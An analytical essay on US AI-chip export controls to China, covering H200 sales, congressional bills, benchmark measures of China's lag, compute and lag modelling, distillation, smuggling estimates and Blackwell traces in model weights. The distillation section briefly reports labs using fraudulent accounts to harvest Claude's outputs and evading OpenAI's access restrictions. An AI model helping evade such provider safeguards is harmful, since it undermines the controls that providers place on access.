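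The sales would also give China high-bandwidth memory, which BIS has restricted since 2024. Each H200 contains 141 gigabytes. A Chinese company can't easily move that memory to a Huawei chip, but it doesn't need to if it can buy the whole accelerator.

I think this is a strong objection to the numbers in the policy, though not to the principle. A government could sell old chips in quantities small enough to make little difference. The rule's cap doesn't do that, because it depends on past American purchases and not on what China could do with the chips. Lutnick had the H20 in mind when he described selling China the fourth-best option, but the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. When Trump approved the H200, the only clearly better chips Nvidia was selling were Blackwells.

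### Too old to hold a market

Opponents of controls, by contrast, complain that the rule lets Nvidia offer Chinese customers a 2024 chip with no promise of a successor, while Huawei can offer a series of new ones. American customers also get priority, so a surge in their orders could stop deliveries to China. Cloud companies must show the US government a list of their Chinese customers, which those customers and the Chinese government will probably dislike.

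The H200 is still a good chip. Published estimates put the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C at roughly 12,000, below the H200's, and the 910C's memory is slower. CUDA runs on both old and new Nvidia chips, so a programmer who works on an H200 maintains skills that will be useful on a Rubin. The age of the chip may therefore matter less to developers' loyalty than opponents suggest.

But Beijing also influences Chinese companies' choice. When BIS announced the rule, David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy, according to a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Financial Express reports that Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products to China in November 2026. If Beijing won't let companies depend on American chips, offering better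 ones might persuade it to, but would also strengthen the security objection.

The range of suitable chips may also shrink with time. As Huawei improves, Nvidia needs a better chip to stay attractive, but the limit of 21,000 is fixed. If Washington raised the limit to keep pace with Huawei, Chinese progress would decide what the United States was willing to sell. The defence that there is little point in withholding what China can make for itself holds only if China can make enough of it, because a country that can produce a good chip in small numbers still gains a lot from buying another million.

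### A limit that moves

Trump seems to see the limit as a delay. In November 2026 he told Fox News that "in two years or three years" he would allow Blackwell sales, because Nvidia would have something better by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* also quotes him calling the chips sold so far "semi-obsolete". Since his term ends in January 2029, the decision would probably fall to his successor.

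Selling China older chips would delay its access to computing power but not cap it. If each generation of chips is much more powerful than the last, China would stay behind but eventually get every level of computing power that America had. That could be acceptable to someone who cares about the military balance at any one time. It is less reassuring to someone who worries about a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon, because China would get enough computing power for it a few years later. In that case, the delay would be useful only if governments and companies used it to prepare.

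### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon take part of this decision away from the president. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The first, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban in an updated version as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories of them. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would first negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply its controls to foreign companies, which would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. A fourth bill that wasn't part of Scott's approval,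 the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that it passed the House in January but hadn't cleared the Senate by mid-November. The AI Overwatch Act now has its own provisions on remote access. None of the four bills was law in early December, and negotiators hadn't released the final text of the defence bill. An 18-month ban passed that month would expire in mid-2028, before Trump's two years are up. Neither version of the ban, as reported, would clearly end licensed sales of the H200.

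## Whether controls hold back Chinese frontier models

Most measurements find that Chinese models take four to eight months to match American ones, and both sides can cite that lag as support. If compute matters as much as Amodei says, the lag should be substantial and should grow as frontier training needs more chips. It should be small, and new restrictions should hardly change it, if Huang is right that China already has enough computing power. Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that the controls slow China "a bit", which he counts as failure. Supporters of the controls answer that half a year is a long time in this field, and that the lag would be longer without smuggling and copying.

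### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was on average four months behind the world's best model. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day by finding when the world's best model had last scored no higher than that day's top open-weight model. From January 2023 to October 2025, it had found an average lag of about three months.

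The four-month figure depends on what counts as "no better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher raises the figure to six months.

Published estimates of the lag also differ partly because they count from different starting dates. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini. It was five months behind counting from Gemini's release, and more than eight counting from GPT-5's.

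The lag of open models also differs from the lag of Chinese models, because several of the best open models before 2025 came from Meta and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Epoch AI's direct comparison of the two countries found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The rise in the open-model lag from three months to four is therefore very little evidence of how the controls have affected Chinese models.

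The US government's figures are at the long end. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, from hacking to mathematics, and a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

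1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 14, so if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

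On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from tests that its developers couldn't have seen. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI may have an incentive to find a lag because it belongs to the same department as BIS, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

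By July the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model, which the Beijing company Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. On PortBench, however, it did no better than DeepSeek V4.

The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, attempted five times each, on which GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one of these, a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human expert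 about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025.

The institute warned against assuming that the trend would continue. Its comparison models dated from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. This kind of lag measures how long ago American models passed the level that Chinese models have now reached, so it doesn't predict how long China will take to match later American advances. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking, so the gap in that area, at least, had probably stopped closing.

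### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, did more than any other model to persuade Americans that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena, in which people vote for the answer they prefer.

A week later, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi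 K3 turned none. Both results can be right, since a model can write attractive web pages and still be months behind on harder tasks.

In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence published the most optimistic reading for China. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), he found that the best Chinese model scored 3% below the best American one on the benchmark LiveBench, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. He thought this raised questions about how useful the export controls were. But percentage gaps shrink anyway as scores approach 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, so DeepSeek's model still missed about 14% more points than Anthropic's.

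The most recent reports, however, suggest that Chinese models are behind. 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that it could grow to nine. He reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an Artificial Analysis index, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations had consistently shown China behind for a year while people kept describing it as about to win.

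### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, but users also want to know how often it succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the most capable American models in six or seven. With so few attempts the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large. A hacker can keep trying, and at a 10% success rate, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. A company using a model to run its payroll can't rely on repeated attempts. Retrying also uses more compute, so unreliability hurts those with the fewest chips most.

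Public tests overstate the ability of models that developers have tuned to them. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can err in the opposite direction. To keep their questions secret, testers often use models hosted by outside companies, and a badly configured host can lower a good model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores.

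Closed models can make the measured lag either too short or too long. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, so it may miss an American model that its developer holds back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The measured lag would then be too short. A strong Chinese model that nobody outside has seen would make it too long. The closed Chinese models in Epoch's data don't suggest a hidden lead. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, from a line it has usually kept closed, came out on the same day as Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower, at 150.2.

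A benchmark also needs only one working copy of a model. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on H200 and B200 chips, though DeepSeek can't legally buy a B200. The test therefore couldn't show whether DeepSeek had enough chips to offer the model to hundreds of millions of people. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. User numbers and revenue also depend on consumer demand, prices and foreign distrust of Chinese companies, so they measure the chip shortage only indirectly.

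But a model can be months behind and still be very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming work that Anthropic made its money from, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's famous R1 for paid work.

### Each country's share of compute

Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, which would give China 6% of the two countries' total. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues surveyed the world's large AI supercomputers and found that about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of only five to one. Their survey covered a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners had good reason to avoid being counted. American companies have also built a great deal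 since. Counts by location also assign a data centre in Malaysia to Malaysia even if a Chinese company rents all of it.

A company's ability to train a frontier model depends more on the compute it can use than on the total its country owns. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. ByteDance and Alibaba have much more compute than those two, but also many more customers to serve. A compute deficit of about tenfold is a reasonable middle estimate, though anything from fivefold to 16-fold is defensible.

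### What a deficit costs in time

The simplest way to turn a compute deficit into a lag is to suppose that both countries improve at the same rate. Call a developer's compute, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it, its effective compute. If this grows g-fold a year on both sides and China starts with 1/k of the American amount, China needs t years to reach today's American level, where

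g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g.

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have contributed perhaps another factor of three, so g is about 15. A tenfold deficit then means a lag of ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. With efficiency gains alone, at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, the lag was 20 months. The new estimate is about half that because a trailing company also buys more chips every year.

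The calculation also works backwards. A lag of four months corresponds to a deficit of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5-fold. The result depends on algorithmic progress, which researchers find hard to measure. This table keeps the growth of compute at fivefold a year:

| Algorithmic progress per year | g | Lag from a tenfold deficit | Lag from a 16-fold deficit | Deficit implied by a four-month lag | Deficit implied by an eight-month lag |
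|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.5 | 14 months | 17 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 3-fold | 15 | 10 months | 12 months | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 4-fold | 20 | 9 months | 11 months | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 7 months | 8.5 months | 3.7 | 14 |

Faster progress shortens the lag that a given compute deficit produces, because the compute needed to match the leader's current models falls faster. A short lag can therefore hide a large deficit. CAISI's eight-month lag is about what a tenfold deficit should produce if progress is fairly fast. With Epoch's four-month lag and threefold progress, China is performing as if it had four times the compute it has.

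Comparisons of individual models suggest that something besides ordinary progress is helping Chinese developers. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, yet the two have similar scores, 148.2 and 150.0. Even at Amodei's fourfold rate, the months between the two releases should have only halved the compute required, which leaves a factor of nearly six unexplained. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true factor might be three or ten, and tuning to public tests probably explains some of it.

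On this model, doubling China's compute shortens its lag by about three months (12 × ln 2 / ln 15), however long the lag is to begin with. Even a policy that halved the number of chips available to Chinese developers would therefore add only about three months to their lag.

The model also shows why Chris McGuire's prediction, that the shortage will hurt China more over time, is hard to test. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute threefold, while algorithms improved threefold a year on both sides, the lag, measured back from the day a Chinese model appears, would grow by a little over two months a year. That is about the difference between Epoch's two definitions of catching up, so McGuire could be right for a couple of years before anyone could see it in the data. Epoch suspects that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much so far, but thinks American construction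 may widen it soon.

### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and collects the answers as training data, often with the reasoning that led to them. The rival has already paid for the expensive part, which is finding out by trial and error what good answers look like.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

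Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the 4 billion or so that are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, though, they yielded only a little over 1 billion tokens. On Anthropic's numbers, copying Claude can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress, unless Anthropic missed most of the copying. DeepSeek has said it didn't deliberately train R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

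DeepSeek's own experiments show that distillation can pass much of a model's ability at a particular task to a smaller model, but not to a tiny one. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a difficult school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while a version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Results on one kind of task tend to exaggerate the benefit, because a distilled model often does worse on everything its training answers didn't cover.

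Epoch's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation saves several-fold in compute across a broad range of tasks, but not the full tenfold. One reason is that a model learns long, many-step work largely through its own trial and error, and the developer has to supply the chips for that. In the model above, a threefold saving would be worth about five months, so a Chinese lag of four months would become nine if American companies stopped the copying. Ahmed also expects tighter defences against distillation to help lengthen the lag.

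The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes the stronger claim that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That may be true of some companies, but it is hard to establish for the country as a whole, because an American company can see the questions it receives but not how much its answers improved a rival's model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's poor results in hacking. That makes sense because American companies block many hacking requests and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, which leaves less to copy. But learning to carry out a long attack also takes a lot of trial and error, which requires computing power, so a shortage of chips would produce the same weakness.

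Distillation weakens the effect of chip controls, but it doesn't show that chips are unimportant. According to Mallaby, McGuire expects the controls to matter more if American companies release their best models to fewer people. A Chinese developer would then have to do more of the work itself, with its own chips.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories efficient

Opponents of the controls explain the short lag differently. They say the chip shortage forced Chinese researchers to get more out of each chip. Brundage and Werner call this an unintended effect of the controls, but they think the controls slowed China's progress on balance.

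The argument that export controls encourage innovation has some merit. After Nvidia slowed the links between chips to make the H800 legal to export, DeepSeek set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between them. It also developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about earlier text, and a form of reinforcement learning that does without one of the large models such training usually needs. A company with more chips has less reason to take risks on ideas like these, because it loses more when a training run fails.

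But Epoch doubts that less compute makes a lab more inventive overall, since most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, produced the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and the first reasoning models. They and Anthropic also pay better. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

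The evidence from prices is also mixed. On tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. That gap doesn't only reflect efficiency, because Opus was an expensive model to begin with and prices include profit. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more. So OpenAI, which has far more chips, had built a model about as capable and not much more expensive a few weeks earlier.

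Even if a shortage of chips produced better methods, American companies could also use any that are published, as Amodei argued about DeepSeek's methods. The exception would be methods that help only companies with few chips.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers usually complain about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and that it had never been short of money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributed this to using less compute for training.

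Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research while his own team used most of its supply just to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%. Epoch quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". According to Ahmed, Zhipu has since reportedly delayed a release because it lacked chips.

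When BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. His comment implies that Chinese companies had come to depend on chips they rent abroad. It also implies that the rule would hurt Tencent's Chinese competitors too, which a company president has reason to say.

These people have reasons to exaggerate. A shortage of chips is a respectable excuse for a weaker model, and complaints might persuade Washington to relax the rules or Beijing to subsidise more chips. Yet Tang's company had just gone public when he spoke, and it can't have wanted investors to think it was falling behind. The companies' behaviour also fits their complaints. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they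 can get them, at least for the next few years. A study of model weights reports signs that some of these developers trained on banned Blackwells.

Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs is probably false for frontier developers, but that doesn't mean the controls caused the whole shortage.

### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because there is no version of China without them to compare against. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, because ChatGPT came out the following month and started a rush into language models in both countries. The H800 also stayed legal to export to China for another year, and Chinese companies kept training with chips they had bought earlier. Chinese models' longest lag behind US models in Epoch's data is 14 months, and recent lags are about half that. That doesn't mean the controls made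 Chinese models better, because Chinese developers started late and could shorten the lag quickly once they knew what worked.

Other companies offer only partial comparisons, but they show that access to chips is not enough. Mistral, in France, could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, and its models are still behind the best Chinese ones. By Epoch's speculative estimate, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Comparing companies within China doesn't settle whether the controls hold them back either. BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, and 17 months later Zhipu released what CAISI thought was probably the best open-weight model in the world. But the ban on advanced chips already covered every Chinese company, so the listing may have added little, and Zhipu could still have used rented or diverted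 chips.

The lag also depends on what Americans do. If American investors doubled their spending on chips and nothing changed in China, the deficit would double and the lag would grow by about three months. The extra spending would have caused that growth, though a supporter of the controls might credit them for it. A big American disappointment, or a long pause in American training, would likewise shorten the lag without any Chinese progress.

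A lack of money probably also explains part of China's chip deficit. The leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so if developers bought chips in proportion to their revenue, Chinese developers would have about a tenth as many even without controls. That calculation overstates the gap, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for chips out of their other businesses, and the licences they obtained for H200s suggest they wanted far more than they had. Beijing has also caused some of the present shortage by holding back imports of H200s that Washington had approved.

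The controls' effect on the lag is therefore the time Chinese developers lost by not having the chips they would otherwise have bought, minus whatever they recovered through smuggling, renting and distillation. If they would have twice their present compute without the controls, the controls add about three months to the lag. If they would have four times as much, the controls add about six months, and Chinese models would be roughly level with American ones today without the controls. The six-month figure is probably too high, since it assumes that Chinese companies would have used the extra compute for training as effectively as American ones, and that they would still have gained from distilling models no better than their own.

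## How much restricted computing power reaches China anyway

A ban on chip sales holds Chinese developers back only if they can't get the same computing power some other way. They have three main ways to get it:

- Diversion: smugglers buy controlled chips outside China, usually through a company that poses as the final customer, and ship them in. This breaks US law.
- Rental: a Chinese company pays a data-centre operator in another country for time on its chips. Until November 2026 this was generally legal.
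- Chinese-controlled capacity abroad: a Chinese company owns a data centre in another country, or has a local operator build one mainly for its use.

Rental was legal because the controls governed where a chip went, not who used it (HeadTopics, *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*). In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on rented servers there, and planned to take the finished models home (Fortune, 2025).

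Owning the chips is legally riskier, because since October 2023 a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to buy advanced chips in any country. But a local company can buy them and let a Chinese company use all of them. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, costing more than $2.5 billion, for ByteDance's use. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), those chips equal about 82,000 H100s. The main estimates of leakage exclude such arrangements because they count only chips that physically entered China.

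### Estimates of smuggling

The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch combined two estimates. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 H100s, were diverted or disappeared. Epoch reduces this total because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises the result to account for undiscovered smuggling.

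The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. In a rough calculation, if China received three quarters of the chips in the largest case, which involves the server maker Supermicro, and half of those in the next largest, which involves Megaspeed, the total including smaller cases is about 190,000 H100 equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. The true total is then about 600,000 if they have found a quarter of all smuggling, 190,000 if they have found 80%, and 1.5 million if they have found 10%. Epoch's central assumption is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

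The other estimate starts from sellers inside China, where selling these chips isn't illegal. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 distributors in 2024. Epoch multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips sold per seller each year. This gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The two figures are close, but both estimates have very wide ranges, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

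Other published estimates add little independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used much of the think tank's method for its resale estimate. Some press reports have also misreported the numbers. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* attributes an estimate of about 2 million chips to Epoch, more than four times Epoch's central estimate of 466,000.

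Court cases give firmer numbers, but most remain unproven. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder, whom prosecutors accuse of masterminding the $2.5 billion scheme, has pleaded not guilty. The indictment alleges that most of the middleman's orders went to China, but it gives a value for only some of them, $510 million worth of servers in April and May 2025. In the smaller Hao Global case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of another supplier, Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

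Public documents reveal very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group, searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. Those shipments amount to less than 1% of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

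### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The firm compares the number of accelerators leaving the factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and the second number is consistently smaller. The method is sensible, but it also counts chips in warehouses, on ships or in unreported data centres as missing. The firm keeps much of the detail for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

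The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each one needs. An H200 uses 700 watts and a B200 uses 1,000, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling can add about as much again. The table shows how many chips 1.5 gigawatts could run.

| Assumption | Power per chip | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hopper, counting the whole data centre | 1.4 kilowatts | 1.07 million | 1.07 million |
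| All Blackwell, counting the whole data centre | 2 kilowatts | 750,000 | 1.7 million |
| All Hopper, counting only the chips | 0.7 kilowatts | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| All Blackwell, counting only the chips | 1 kilowatt | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |

The lowest of these figures is compatible with Epoch's estimate that smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100 equivalents during 2025. If smuggling had continued at that rate, Epoch's total would have reached about 1.1 million by early December 2026. The highest would mean smugglers had brought in far more than anyone else has estimated.

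Nanos and colleagues support their claim with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the two governments count differently. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures, even if it is an ordinary office server that anyone may export. Licensed H200s may also account for some of the gap in 2026.

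The price of the servers is better evidence. Shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia in the same statistics average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million, or just over $400,000 each, which is within that range. But the paperwork for those servers described them as electrical components, so smuggled servers may not appear in the server statistics.

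SemiAnalysis puts the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would need about 0.44 gigawatts at two kilowatts each. Even if all the money bought AI servers that reached China, the public figures for 2026 would account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and the firm's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe the biggest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

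Epoch has also analyzed trade data, which suggests a smaller amount over an earlier period. Its *Geopolitics of AI* describes the data as "consistent with more than $3 billion" of chips smuggled through Malaysia, between April 2024 and June 2025 according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. At $300,000 per server, $3 billion would buy about 80,000 chips.

### What is alleged about Megaspeed

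Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 in its inspections. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000, which seem to be mostly Blackwells, in its list of alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't yet visited.

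The Information made a larger allegation, that a network linked to Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary had helped move around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India notes that Reuters couldn't verify this. The chips were H100s, H200s and some A100s, so they can't be the mostly Blackwell chips missing from Bloomberg's count. If both reports are right, Megaspeed's network alone accounts for more than half of Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips.

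Nvidia and Huang say that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia staff visited them, according to UA.News. Nvidia also told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called the claims "far-fetched". Huang later conceded under oath that some chips had reached China. The US and Singapore governments are investigating Megaspeed, and neither has established a violation.

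Confirming by inspection that 86,000 chips are where they should be doesn't show where the other 50,000 are. Nvidia could answer the allegation much more convincingly if it accounted for those 50,000 by serial number.

### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group contain numbers that match the output of Blackwell chips.

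His test relies on the random-looking numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. Software generates them from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but a chip divides the job among many parallel workers, and the chip's design determines how many there are and therefore where the numbers go. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if only 40 share it, the same numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81.

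Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. He checked each match against parts of the model that he had kept out of the search. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 of the processing units that determine the layout, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

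DePue confirmed some matches on real hardware. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced the surviving numbers in the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's numbers, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. A GB200 reproduced all 13 rows he tested from Kimi K3. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and Financial Express reports that it gave the right answer every time.

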